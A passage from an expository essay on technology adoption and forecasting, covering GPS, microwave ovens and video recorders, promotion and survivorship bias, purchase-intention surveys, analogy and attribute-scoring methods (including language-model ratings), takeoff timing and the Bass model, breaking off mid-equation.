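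Some buyers still worried that the distortion might return. The official page *Selective Availability* says that the US government decided in September 2007 to order its next generation of satellites without the feature, and that this removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users. A company designing a product around GPS could now rely on the signal remaining accurate.

Meanwhile, a mandate was putting GPS into mobile phones. In 1996 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that required mobile carriers to locate people who called 911. Carriers could comply by measuring a phone's signal from several towers or by selling phones that could determine their own position, usually with a GPS receiver. Carriers that chose the second method had to get such phones to 95 percent of their subscribers by the end of 2005, and several missed the deadline. Their subscribers might carry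 a GPS receiver for years without having asked for one.

Phone makers spread GPS further by bundling it with their phones. The iPhone 3G had GPS built in, as has nearly every smartphone since. The share of American adults with a GPS receiver has therefore risen with smartphone ownership to about 91 percent. Counting only people who open a map in a normal week would give a lower and more useful number. It would still miss the companies that rely on GPS satellites for precise time, whose customers benefit without adopting GPS themselves.

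GPS also shows that price can be a poor measure of value, since the system has never supported itself by charging for its signal. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported that a study by the research organisation RAND urged the federal government to keep paying for the system because the economy needed it. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) found civilian uses from air traffic control to the internet. Weeden (2025) cites a government-sponsored estimate from 2019 that GPS had produced more than $1.4 trillion in economic benefits for the United States. The exact total is unreliable because it depends on what people would have used instead, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the satellites cost.

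### Microwave ovens and video recorders

Raytheon, an American defence contractor, put the first microwave oven on the market in 1947. It stood nearly six feet tall and cost several thousand dollars, so it sold to customers such as restaurants and ships. In 1955 the stove maker Tappan introduced a version for homes at $1,295, and in 1967 Raytheon's subsidiary Amana brought out a countertop model for $495. In 1971 only about 1 percent of American households had a microwave oven. Most had one by 1990, and more than 80 percent did by the late 1990s.

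Microwave ovens needed more than falling prices to catch on. Steven Schnaars recounts in his 1989 book *Megamistakes* that sales seemed ready to rise in the late 1960s when consumer advocates found that the ovens leaked radiation if someone dropped them from a great height. News reports didn't mention the drop, and many people decided to keep cooking with ordinary heat. Manufacturers and shops also had to teach people how to cook with the ovens, using live demonstrations and recipe books.

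The video recorder began as equipment for broadcasters. Ampex introduced the first practical one in 1956 for about $50,000. Sony offered a black-and-white home machine in 1965 for around $700, with little success. Several other formats came and went before Sony's Betamax reached the United States in 1975, at first built into a cabinet with a television for $2,295. JVC's rival VHS system followed. About 1 percent of American households owned a video recorder in 1980 and roughly two-thirds did by 1990, when a machine cost a few hundred dollars.

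Sony had to explain to people why they might want a video recorder. Its advertisements told viewers that they no longer had to miss the detective series *Kojak* because they were watching *Columbo*. Film studios sued over home recording, which left the product's legal future uncertain until the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984. By then shops had begun to rent out films on tape, which gave people another reason to buy a recorder. Few of the people who had turned one down in 1965 could have foreseen film rental.

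Schnaars concluded that the microwave oven and the video recorder each took more than twenty years to find a large market, but the count depends on the starting date. The microwave oven took that long from its first commercial sale in 1947, and nearly that long from the first home model. The video recorder took more than twenty years from 1956, but only about fifteen from Sony's home machine of 1965. Forecasters estimating how long household products take to catch on should probably count from the first model a household could buy, and should use the same rule for every product they compare.

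### Does a good technology spread by itself?

| Technology | Early price | Later price | Penetration | Help from sellers or governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | $899 in 1994 | $199 with a contract in 2008 | 35% of US adults in 2011, 91% in 2024 | Carrier subsidies, advertising, later requirements |
| GPS receiver | About $3,000 in 1989 | Included in the price of a phone | Over 4 million users worldwide in 2000, then close to smartphone ownership in the US | Military funding, emergency-call rules, bundling |
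| Microwave oven | Several thousand dollars in 1947 | $495 in 1967 | About 1% of US households in 1971, over 80% by the late 1990s | Advertising and demonstrations |
| Video recorder | About $50,000 in 1956 | A few hundred dollars by 1990 | About 1% of US households in 1980, roughly two-thirds by 1990 | Advertising |

None of the four spread by itself. Sellers advertised three of them to consumers for years, and AT&T accepted lower profits so that more people would buy the iPhone. The US government paid for GPS and then made rules that led phone makers to include receivers. The claim that good technologies need no push is therefore false, and it can't support a conclusion about any particular promoted product.

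Most of this adoption was still voluntary. Nobody had to buy a microwave oven, and a family that kept its old stove lost only some convenience. Smartphone adoption was also voluntary for most of the device's rise, though hundreds of millions of dollars went into advertising it. In *Smartphones have taken over our lives and free time*, the historian Cross (2024) finds it curious how readily people took to the device and suggests that radio, television and earlier inventions had slowly prepared them for it. He may well be right, but people who are ready for a product still have to hear about it and be able to afford it, and advertising and subsidies help with both. GPS is the exception, because many people received it through a bundle or a mandate.

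A weaker version of the argument is that good products get some promotion but bad ones need much more, so an unusually expensive campaign is a warning. This is plausible when a seller has already built a factory and is trying to recover the money. But good products may instead get more promotion, because advertising pays best when buyers come back or recommend the product. A company that has tested its product and knows people keep using it can therefore afford to spend more. AT&T subsidised the iPhone after seeing that iPhone customers paid it nearly twice the average each month.

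Forecasters can't calculate spending per user before launch, because nobody yet knows how many people will adopt the product. The measure looks fairer than total spending, but it will always make a campaign for an unwanted product look extravagant afterwards, because the total is divided among so few users. If the usual estimate is right, AT&T spent over $1 million for each customer the Picturephone had at its peak, against a few hundred dollars of subsidy for each iPhone. A smaller problem with this comparison is that the AT&T figure includes development and the iPhone figure doesn't.

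### The failures that nobody recorded

A two-by-two table shows what evidence about promotion would be needed and which part of it is missing.

| | Spread | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted or subsidised | Smartphones, GPS, microwave ovens, video recorders, Minitel | Picturephone, Sceptre, computerphone, Google+ |
| Little promoted | Early email, early text messaging | Almost no record |

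Email spread among researchers in the 1970s without an advertising campaign, although the US government paid for the network it ran on. Mobile operators did little at first to sell text messaging, which young people took up largely on their own. Products like these make the argument attractive because a success without a campaign is a good, memorable story.

The last cell is nearly empty because products that failed without promotion rarely left records. Some of the 800 programs in the App Store on its first weekend must have had hardly any users, and few people today could name one. The same goes for gadgets that an inventor showed to a few shops and then gave up on.

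Without a count of the unpromoted products that failed, nobody can say whether promoted products fail more or less often than unpromoted ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of 100 heavily promoted products failed and that 20 unpromoted products are known to have spread. If another 20 unpromoted products failed, their failure rate was 50 percent and promoted products did worse. But if 1,980 failed unnoticed, the rate was 99 percent and promoted products did far better.

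Filling in the cell would not show what promotion causes either, because companies choose which products to promote and tend to choose those that did well in trials. Promoted products could then succeed more often even if the advertising had no effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar products, or similar towns, that received different amounts of promotion for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

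It is still possible to ask how much a forecaster should learn from seeing a heavy campaign. The answer depends on how much more common heavy campaigns are among failures than among successes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sellers heavily promoted 80 percent of the products that failed and 70 percent of those that succeeded. A forecaster who starts with even odds and then learns of a heavy campaign should put the chance of failure at

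(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75,

or about 53 percent. The news moves the forecast by three points. Someone who started at 80 percent would move to about 82 percent. For a campaign to raise even odds of failure to 75 percent, it would have to be three times as common among failures as among successes.

These percentages apply only to a group of products whose failures somebody could have recorded, such as launches by large companies. Nearly every product in such a group gets a campaign, so a campaign reveals little about whether the product will succeed. If the group also included every abandoned prototype and forgotten app, only 5 percent of failures might have been heavily promoted, instead of 80 percent. Learning of a campaign would then cut the estimated chance of failure from 50 percent to about 7 percent, because it would mostly show that somebody with money believed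 in the product. A forecaster therefore has to choose the reference class before judging how a campaign changes a product's chances.

### Signs that tell successes from failures

Repeat use, measured as the share of people who started in a given month and still use the product, say, six months later, is better evidence. Suppose 60 percent of products that go on to spread keep at least half of their first users for six months, but only 10 percent of eventual failures do. With these invented numbers, a product that had a 50 percent chance of failing before the test has about a 14 percent chance after passing it (0.10 / 0.70). Google+ would have done badly on such a test while its number of accounts was still rising.

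Forecasters can measure repeat use in the first few thousand customers, years before anyone knows how many people will eventually adopt the product. Measuring it across the whole population at the end would make the forecast circular, because a successful product is by definition one that people keep using. But early customers differ from later ones. The Simon also had loyal users, and their loyalty showed only that it suited them at $899, not how many others would want something similar.

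Payment is the next sign, and it counts for most when people spend their own money and see the full price. Buyers of the first iPhones met both conditions better than buyers of the iPhone 3G, who saw $199 in the shop and paid the rest through their monthly bills. A million sales at $399 or more were therefore stronger evidence of demand than a million at the subsidised price. Payment is a poor test for products like GPS, whose signal is free. The closest substitute is what people pay for equipment with no other use, such as a dashboard navigation unit.

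The third sign is use that continues when promotion stops. There was something close to a test of this when American carriers ended phone subsidies, starting with T-Mobile in 2013. Verizon, the last of the large carriers to do so, closed its subsidised contracts to new customers in August 2015 and to everyone in January 2017 (Pressman, 2017). An iPhone that had cost $199 in the shop now cost $650, or about $27 a month over two years. If subsidies alone had been sustaining demand, people should have gone back to simpler phones.

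Smartphone ownership among American adults held steady and then rose after the last subsidies ended. It had grown from between 51 and 58 percent in Pew's 2013 surveys to 77 percent in November 2016. It was still 77 percent in January 2018, a year after the subsidies ended, and 81 percent in February 2019. People reacted to the visible price in other ways. Pressman (2017), in *The Death of the $199 iPhone Marks A New Era For Wireless*, found that many customers were replacing their phones less often and that cheaper brands had become more popular.

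The end of carrier subsidies was an imperfect test of whether people would keep smartphones without promotion. Monthly bills fell as the hidden subsidy disappeared, at AT&T from over $65 in 2013 to under $55, so the total cost of having a smartphone rose much less than the shop price. Instalment plans spread the payment over the same two years as the old contracts. In September 2016, carriers also brought back part of the subsidy by offering a "free" iPhone 7 in exchange for an older model and a two-year commitment, initially losing $300 to $400 or more per phone. Apple and its rivals never stopped advertising. Even so, smartphone ownership survived the end of one large form of promotion, whereas there is no similar evidence for Google+ profiles after YouTube stopped requiring them.

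This sign is informative when the product would work just as well without the support, as a phone does after its discount ends. If Congress stopped funding the GPS satellites, use would eventually collapse, but that would show only that GPS needs satellites. Sellers rarely stop all promotion at once, but free trials and introductory prices regularly expire. The share of customers who then start paying full price and are still using the product some months later combines all three signs.

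## Estimating how many people will want a product

A forecaster can measure repeat use and how many people pay full price only once a product has customers. But a company deciding how big a factory to build needs to estimate the maximum number of customers before the first sale. It can ask potential buyers or experts, look up what happened to a similar product, or score the new product's attributes and compare them with those of products people already have at home.

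Researchers have rarely tested how well any of these methods predicts a ceiling. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), who reviewed the field in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*, note that many published forecasts extend too far into the future to be checked yet. Even after the forecast period ends, the exact ceiling is hard to determine. Most tests therefore use a substitute, such as purchases within a year or ownership on a certain date.

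### Asking buyers

Surveys usually ask people how likely they are to buy a product within a set number of months, with five possible answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a 1989 study in which 70 to 90 percent of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions. Such surveys are cheap, and a company can run one before it has built the product.

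What people say they will buy does help predict sales. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) compared several forecasting methods in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, using one set of data on French car sales, two on American car sales and one on American wireless services. All four methods based on people's stated intentions were more accurate than extending the trend of past sales, and averaging the four gave errors about a third lower than the trend did. But people already knew these products well. Most people who say they will buy a car next year have an idea of what cars cost and what they would use one for, while few people in 1969 would have known this about a Picturephone.

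Some people who plan to buy a product never do, and others buy one without having planned to. Morwitz gives the examples of someone who plans to replace a car within six months but loses their job, and someone with no such plan whose car is wrecked in an accident. She reports that people with a plan are more likely to abandon it than people without one are to buy. A survey can still underestimate total purchases, because people without a plan are usually the large majority. If 50 people in 1,000 intend to buy a car and 60 percent of them do, they buy 30. If 4 percent of the other 950 also buy one, they add 38, which brings the total to 68.

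Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, warn that intentions data often contain systematic biases and that intentions change over time. Interviewing ten times as many people reduces random error but does not reduce these biases.

Forecasters therefore weight each answer by how likely it is to lead to a purchase before adding the answers up. Goodwin and colleagues give example weights of 0.96 for the answer that expresses the strongest intention to buy and 0.36 for the next strongest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 respondents say they will definitely buy and 200 say they probably will. Counting them all gives 300 buyers, but weighting them gives 96 + 72 = 168, plus a few from respondents who gave weaker answers. Researchers can derive the weights from surveys about earlier, similar products by checking how many people who gave each answer went on to buy. For a product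 unlike any earlier one, forecasters have to use weights from products that people found easier to imagine.

The weights used to convert stated intentions into purchase forecasts may not carry over between types of product. According to *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, purchases of durable goods rose linearly with stated intention, but for branded packaged goods the relationship changed at a threshold. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also conclude that surveys need a conversion scale, and recommend asking people for the probability that they will buy instead of a yes or no.

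Goodwin and colleagues point out that respondents know little about a product not yet on sale, and that many will decide whether to buy it only after hearing what other buyers think. People also overstate their interest in products that make them look good, such as exercise machines, and understate their interest in gas-guzzling cars. The bias may depend on how new the product is. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy really new products than to buy improved versions of familiar ones.

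Asking people whether they will buy a product can also change what they do, because those who have predicted a purchase are more likely to make it. MarketingProfs describes a way to measure how much this effect makes surveys look more accurate than they are. The researchers used survey answers to estimate what similar people outside the survey would have said, then compared how closely intentions matched purchases among surveyed and unsurveyed people. After applying the method to a French online grocer, cars and personal computers, they concluded that intentions predict behaviour less well than people had thought. Sales forecasts mostly concern people who were not surveyed, so it is misleading to compare intentions with purchases only among respondents.

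Some changes to the question seem to help. Goodwin and colleagues report that answers were more reliable when the question was about a specific brand, and when respondents compared several versions of a product. They also describe a study by Van Ittersum and Feinberg, who asked university students how likely they were to own a mobile phone with GPS by each of several future dates. After statistical smoothing, the forecasts were very accurate. But the study covered one product and one group of students, checked the forecasts against only eight data points, and looked no more than 24 months ahead.

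An alternative is conjoint analysis, in which people choose between imaginary products with different features and prices, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them. It is useful for estimating what share of an existing market a better television might win, but for a new kind of product, the forecaster has to estimate the market's size some other way. Meeran, Jahanbin and colleagues, in *When do changes in consumer preferences make forecasts from choice-based conjoint models unreliable?*, add that these forecasts may become less accurate when people's preferences shift, as they often do once a new product is on sale.

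Intention surveys are best for forecasting the first year or two of sales, which are often much smaller than the number of people who will eventually buy the product. A perfectly accurate survey in 1971 would have found few Americans planning to buy a microwave oven the following year, and its results would not have shown that a large majority of households would eventually have one.

### Asking experts, and Gourville's factor of nine

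In the company surveys that Goodwin and colleagues cite, managers' judgement was the most common way to forecast sales of a new product. Managers know things that customers don't, such as the planned price and what competitors are working on. But a manager who needs money for a project may exaggerate its prospects, and one who has worked on it for years may sincerely overestimate them. Noll complained that AT&T's researchers passed on only the encouraging findings about the Picturephone, which they could have done for either reason.

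Groups can forecast better than individuals if the members don't simply follow the most senior person. In the Delphi method, experts forecast anonymously, read a summary of the group's forecasts and arguments, and then revise their own. Goodwin and colleagues think this may help estimate ceilings, though the evidence comes from other fields. They are more doubtful about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens. A contract needs a settlement date, and nobody knows in advance when a product will reach its ceiling.

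*Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (Gourville, 2006) offers an explanation for why sellers and buyers disagree so much. It starts from loss aversion, the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Switching to a new product usually involves both a gain and a loss. For example, someone who rides a Segway on errands gets there faster but gives up the exercise of walking.

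Let *G* be the value of what a buyer gains by switching and *L* the value of what she gives up, as a neutral observer would judge them. The neutral observer recommends switching when *G*/*L* is greater than 1. Gourville argues that buyers overvalue what they already have by a factor of about three, so the buyer compares *G* with 3*L*. Sellers overvalue the new product by about the same factor and compare 3*G* with *L*. Dividing the seller's ratio by the buyer's gives

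(3*G* / *L*) ÷ (*G* / 3*L*) = 9.

If a product's gains are worth 1.5 times its losses, the seller sees a ratio of gains to losses of 4.5 to 1 and expects a hit, while the buyer sees 0.5 to 1 and keeps what she has. By this reasoning, an ordinary buyer will switch only if the gains are more than three times the losses, but a seller may expect success when the gains are only a third of the losses.

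Experiments support the buyers' factor. Thaler, a behavioural economist, and his colleagues gave coffee mugs to some people and asked what price they would sell them for. Others, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums of money. In one trial the owners wanted $7.12 on average, while the others valued the mug at $3.12. In another the figures were $7.00 and $3.50. Similar experiments with lottery tickets, hunting licences and fine wines gave ratios between two and four, and Gourville settles on three. In a related experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch found that 56% of students who could choose freely took a mug and 44% took a bar of chocolate, but only about one in ten of those who already had one of the two agreed to swap.

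Applying these ratios to new technology is a stretch. A mug's owner had to give it up, but someone who bought a microwave oven could keep the stove. The ratio should be larger for products that replace something people own than for products used alongside it.

Gourville has no separate measurement of how developers value their own products. He reasons that they live with a product for so long that it becomes normal to them, so they value it as other people value their possessions. He also cites experiments in which people who know the answer to a puzzle overestimate how many others will solve it. Those experiments suggest that developers will overestimate how obvious their product's benefits are, but they don't show by how much. Gourville got the nine-to-one mismatch by multiplying a measured factor by an assumed one, although the article's summary attributes it to studies.

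Nine is therefore a rule of thumb. If each factor could be anywhere from 2 to 4, their product could be anywhere from 4 to 16. Multiplying them also assumes that both biases are at full strength in the same case, but some developers use the old product every day and know its merits.

Gourville's factor of nine concerns how much people value a product, so a forecaster can't correct a company's sales forecast by dividing it by nine. Sales can fall by far more or far less than value does. If everyone values a gadget at slightly more than its price, a small drop in value can wipe out all sales. The Segway sold about 6,000 units in 18 months against a projection of 50,000 to 100,000, which was 8 to 17 times too high. That seems to fit the rule, but it is weak evidence of the usual gap because Gourville chose the Segway for being a famous disappointment.

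The argument is more useful as a reason for sellers to include in their forecasts what a buyer must give up, as well as what the buyer gains. Gourville sorts innovations by how much the product changes and how much the buyer's behaviour has to change. Google's search engine was much better than its rivals and worked through a familiar page, so people had almost nothing to lose by switching. The Dvorak keyboard offered slightly faster typing, but people first had to relearn how to type. Products that offer large benefits but require large changes in behaviour, such as the early mobile phone, tend to spread slowly.

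### Analogy with earlier products

Forecasting by analogy means finding an earlier product that resembles the new one and assuming the new one will do about as well. It uses what buyers did in the past instead of asking people to predict their own behaviour. Before the American satellite television service DirecTV went on sale, its forecasters asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more as colour television did in the 1960s or as cable television did in the 1980s.

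The choice of analogy can decide the forecast. The Computerworld writer compared the iPhone with the Newton, an earlier handheld Apple product that failed. A comparison with the mobile phone would have been just as natural and would have led to the opposite forecast. According to Goodwin and colleagues, people tend to choose analogies that are recent, easy to remember or only superficially similar, and to stick with their first one even when someone shows them a better one.

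In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products* (2011), the same three researchers tested whether choosing analogies more carefully improves forecasts. According to their later review, they compared products on 13 factors, including portability and how many days an average consumer had to work to afford the product. They found only weak evidence that the most similar products gave better forecasts than products picked at random. Using several analogies worked better than using one, but using more than five added little.

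That test concerned annual sales. Goodwin and colleagues consider analogies unreliable for estimating the ceiling, because market size is likely to change between one launch and the next. Using penetration instead of units sold accounts for population growth, but not for a product that suits a different group of people. Survivorship bias also tends to make a ceiling taken from earlier products too high, because failed products rarely have a sales record long enough to copy.

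Analogies are still useful for checking someone else's forecast. A seller who predicts that half of all households will buy a kitchen gadget should be able to name several earlier gadgets that reached that many homes, and explain why the new one is more like them than like the gadgets that ended up unused.

### Scoring a product's attributes

The fourth method uses many earlier products at once. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) asked whether people's perceptions of a technology are enough to predict how many people own it. They surveyed 678 American adults in March and April 2022 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The surveys covered 65 technologies that had reached the market between 2002 and 2018, from smart televisions to self-tying shoes.

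Respondents first marked which products they recognised and which ones someone in their household owned. Each then rated a few of the products they recognised on a scale from 1 to 7. The main analysis used four attributes: usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and social influence (how far people use the product because others want or advise them to). Usefulness is close to Rogers's "relative advantage", and ease of use is the opposite of his "complexity". Respondents judged what people in general would think, so that products with very few owners could also be rated.

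In January 2025 the researchers ran the ownership questions again with 683 respondents. In 2026 they also asked two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to rate the same technologies on the same questions without searching the web. They left out perceived value for money, partly because a product not yet on sale may not have a price.

The statistical model works with the odds of ownership, which are the share of owners divided by the share of non-owners. If *p* is the share who own a technology, then

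log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × usefulness + *b*₂ × enjoyment + *b*₃ × ease + *b*₄ × influence + *b*₅ × log(age + 1),

where age is the number of years since the technology reached American consumers. The researchers did not allow any of the *b* weights to be negative. To test the model they removed one technology, estimated the weights from the other 64, predicted the ownership of the missing one, and repeated this for all 65. The error is the average distance between prediction and survey result, so a prediction of 20 percent for a product that 27 percent own is wrong by 7 points.

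| Information used for the prediction | Mean error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other technologies | 15.1 |
| Years on the market | 14.4 |
| Years on the market and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Years on the market and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Years on the market and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Human ratings cut the error by 17 percent compared with age alone, and Opus's ratings cut it by 51 percent. To check whether this was luck, the researchers reran the analysis 100 times, each time giving every technology the Opus ratings of another, chosen at random. The error was higher than with the real ratings in all 100 runs, averaging 14.8 points.

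An error of 7 points is still large for most of these products, since half of them were in 8.4 percent or fewer of respondents' households in 2022. The average also includes products that almost nobody owns, for which a large error is unlikely. For the 26 technologies that at least 60 percent of respondents recognised, the error was 9.9 points with Opus's ratings and 13.3 with human ones. These estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a popular product, such as an air fryer, from an unpopular one, such as an automatic pot stirrer, but not to decide how many units to make.

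Ease of use had the largest weight with all three sets of ratings. With Opus's ratings, a technology that scored one standard deviation higher on ease of use had about twice the odds of being owned, which would raise ownership from 10 percent to about 18 percent. Several of the attributes rise and fall together, so the model may divide the weight among them arbitrarily. For this reason, Vartanova and colleagues advise against concluding that ease matters more than usefulness, which would contradict the usual reading of Rogers.

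The attributes did not help predict how ownership changed from 2022 to 2025. A forecast of no change was off by 3.2 percentage points on average. Using 2022 ownership and age reduced the error to 2.56 points, and adding the attributes left it between 2.55 and 2.61, depending on who had supplied the ratings. This was a weak test, because ownership of most of the technologies hardly changed in three years. But a few changed considerably, and the ratings did not help tell them apart. Ownership rose from 53 to 66 percent for air fryers and from 25 to 37 percent for video doorbells, while it fell from 39 to 34 percent for smart speakers.

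### The problem of hindsight

The language models produced their ratings in 2026, when their training data already included years of reviews and news about these products. The survey's ownership figures had never been published, so the models could not have copied them. But text about air fryers shows that many people own one, which could have raised the ratings for usefulness or ease. The ratings would then partly reflect the outcome they were supposed to predict.

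The ratings for social influence are somewhat suspect. The two language models' ratings of this attribute were close to each other but hardly correlated with the human ratings (0.03 and 0.11). Vartanova and colleagues think the models were in effect rating how widely people use the product. If so, the attribute was close to an estimate of ownership.

To check for hindsight, the researchers had an earlier and a later version of each language model rate 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025. They compared Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 with GPT-5.5. The later version's training data could include whether a product succeeded, even if the product had only just come out when the earlier version's data ended. If hindsight affects ratings, the later version should rate the successes higher and the failures lower than the earlier one does.

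The ratings showed no such pattern. Among the few products whose outcome had become known between the two versions, ratings of successes and failures shifted in the same direction. The Claude models' ratings moved least for the products that the later version had learned the most about. Ratings of the 65 older technologies also shifted, although nothing important about those technologies had changed, so much of the movement probably came from differences in how each version uses the scale.

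This is some evidence that learning how a technology turned out doesn't strongly affect a model's ratings. It can't settle the matter for the 65 technologies behind the main result. Both versions of each model had information about how those turned out, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how a model without that information would have rated them. Vartanova and colleagues acknowledge this and call the check suggestive.

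The human ratings have a milder form of the same problem. Respondents in 2022 had seen air fryers in their friends' kitchens, and they rated only products they had heard of. Even the error of 12.0 points therefore doesn't come from a forecast made before launch. A fair test would collect ratings of products that nobody owns yet, keep the model's weights fixed, and count the owners some years later.

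### Working through one product: a humanoid robot for the home

Vartanova and colleagues have made such a test possible by publishing 2027 ownership predictions for eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026. The predictions are highest for an ultrasonic chef's knife, at 5.6 percent based on Opus's ratings and 7.9 percent based on GPT-5.5's. For a humanoid home robot such as the 1X Neo, they are 1.04 and 0.44 percent.

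The first step is to restate the claim so that someone can check it: "In a survey of American adults in 2027, between 0.4 and 1.1 percent will say that they or someone in their household owns a humanoid home robot." This measures ownership, so a robot counts even if nobody uses it.

The next step would be an intention survey. If 20 of 1,000 people said they would definitely buy such a robot within a year and 80 said they probably would, the example weights would give 0.96 × 20 + 0.36 × 80 = 48 buyers, or 4.8 percent. That figure is probably too high, because few respondents have lived with such a robot or thought hard about its price. A maker's own forecast deserves even more suspicion, particularly if it describes the housework the robot will do but leaves out the space it takes up and the time its owner spends supervising it.

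For analogies, the 65 technologies include five robots.

| Robot | Reached US consumers | Owned in 2022 | Owned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic vacuum cleaner | 2002 | 21.6% | 24.8% |
| AI toy robot | 2016 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Robotic lawn mower | 2015 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Robot nanny | 2016 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Window-cleaning robot | 2010 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Average ownership of the five products in 2025 was 5.7 percent, but the vacuum cleaner accounts for nearly all of that, and the median was only 1.0 percent. Someone who thought only of the vacuum cleaner, by far the best known of the five, would start from 25 percent. All five had been on the market for at least nine years by 2025, whereas the humanoid will have been on the market for at most two in 2027.

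The attribute model also has little evidence about products this new. The youngest technology in its data was four years old at the first survey, so a prediction for one or two years after launch extends the age effect beyond the observed range. The ratings also contain no information about supply. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so even 0.44 percent would mean about 570,000 homes with a humanoid robot. If manufacturers can deliver only 50,000 to American homes by the end of 2027, penetration can't exceed 0.04 percent, however attractive people find the robots. Checking supply takes an afternoon and may be more useful than all the other estimates combined.

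The 2027 figures provide little evidence about the ceiling on penetration, which has to be estimated separately. Four of the five earlier robots are at about 2 percent or below and one is at 25 percent, so a forecaster might start with a four-in-five chance that humanoids remain a niche product and a one-in-five chance of something much larger. Five cases are very few, and none is a close match, since each of those robots does one job and a humanoid is meant to do many. A humanoid that reliably did most of the housework would have a larger relative advantage than any of them. The forecaster must also specify whether much better robots sold ten years from now would count as the same product. Forecasting how fast penetration might rise towards the ceiling requires timing models, which need their own estimates.

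Scoring the 2027 predictions will require a much larger survey than the 683-person one they were based on. In a sample of that size, 0.44 percent is three people and 1.04 percent is seven, so a couple of robot enthusiasts could determine which language model's ratings did better.

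## Estimating when uptake will accelerate and how fast it will run

A forecaster who has estimated how many people will eventually buy a product still has to estimate when they will buy it. Suppose half of all homes will eventually have a humanoid robot. A company that builds a factory to supply them may do well if those customers buy within ten years, but go bankrupt if they take forty. Forecasters usually first predict the year of takeoff, when sales will jump, and then how fast the remaining buyers will follow.

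### When sales take off

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, found that sales of new household durables stayed low at first and then jumped, by more than 400 percent on average, rather than following the smooth curve that marketing textbooks usually draw. The managers they talked to knew little about this pattern and tended to forecast growth in a straight line. A manager with such a forecast is likely to be disappointed in the early years and may cancel the product shortly before it would have taken off.

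To distinguish a takeoff from an ordinary good year, Golder and Tellis set a threshold for percentage sales growth that is lower for products that already sell more. Takeoff is the first year in which growth crosses the threshold. A fixed percentage wouldn't work. To use invented numbers, a product that goes from 2,000 sales to 6,000 has grown by 200 percent and still reached hardly anyone, while one that goes from 400,000 to 800,000 has grown by only 100 percent but may well have taken off. Golder and Tellis applied the same sales-dependent threshold to every product and report that it identified the takeoff correctly in over 90 percent of categories.

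To predict the date, they used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that takeoff happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. If *h*₁ is this chance in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance that a product is still waiting after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ).

Suppose a product whose uptake has not yet accelerated has a 10 percent chance of reaching that point in each of the first three years and a 20 percent chance in each of the next three. After six years, 0.9³ × 0.8³, or 37 percent, of such products would still not have reached it. In the real model, the yearly chance depended mainly on the product's price, its penetration and the year of its launch.

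Sixteen product categories launched after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch. By then penetration was 1.7 percent and the price had fallen to 63 percent of the launch price. The expected error in predicting takeoff was 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years for predictions made one year ahead. Predictions this accurate can help a company plan, but the error figures apply only to products that did take off.

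Golder and Tellis warn that their explanatory variables may depend on sales as well as affect them. A lower price attracts buyers, but more buyers also let a manufacturer produce in larger batches and charge less. The model can therefore predict takeoff well without showing how much of it the price caused, so the figure for price is not advice to cut prices by 37 percent. The model also needs a price for each future year, which forecasters have to guess at launch.

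Many of the products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100. Amana's countertop microwave oven, which cost $495 in 1967, fits the pattern, since about 1 percent of American households had a microwave oven four years later. But these prices are in the dollars of the time, and $495 in 1967 would be well over $4,000 now, so they are weak evidence of what a buyer today will pay.

Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2008), in *Global Takeoff of New Products*, extended the work to 16 products in 31 countries. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway, followed by the other Nordic countries, the United States and parts of Europe. Time to takeoff depended on a country's culture and wealth, the type of product, and whether the product had already taken off elsewhere. A six-year average from the United States is therefore a poor starting point for forecasting takeoff in a developing country.

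Based on the post-war average, a home robot launched in the United States in 2026 would take off around 2032, if it takes off at all. About 2.2 million households, or 1.7 percent, would own one by then. Both predictions that Vartanova and colleagues published for 2027 are below that level. If either proves right, the low number wouldn't be a sign of failure, because most products that succeeded also had few owners after one or two years.

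### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published an equation for how adoption proceeds once it has begun. Let *F* be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. It starts at 0 and approaches 1. Penetration is *m* × *F*, where *m* is the ceiling. The Bass model is

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*) × (1 − *F*).

The left side is the speed of adoption, as a share of all eventual adopters per year. On the right, 1 − *F* is the share who have yet to adopt. Each of them adopts at a yearly rate of *p* + *qF*. The constant *p* is the rate at which people adopt independently of others, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The term *qF* is the rate at which they adopt by imitating others, and it grows with the number of existing adopters.

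Starting from *F* = 0 at time 0, the solution is

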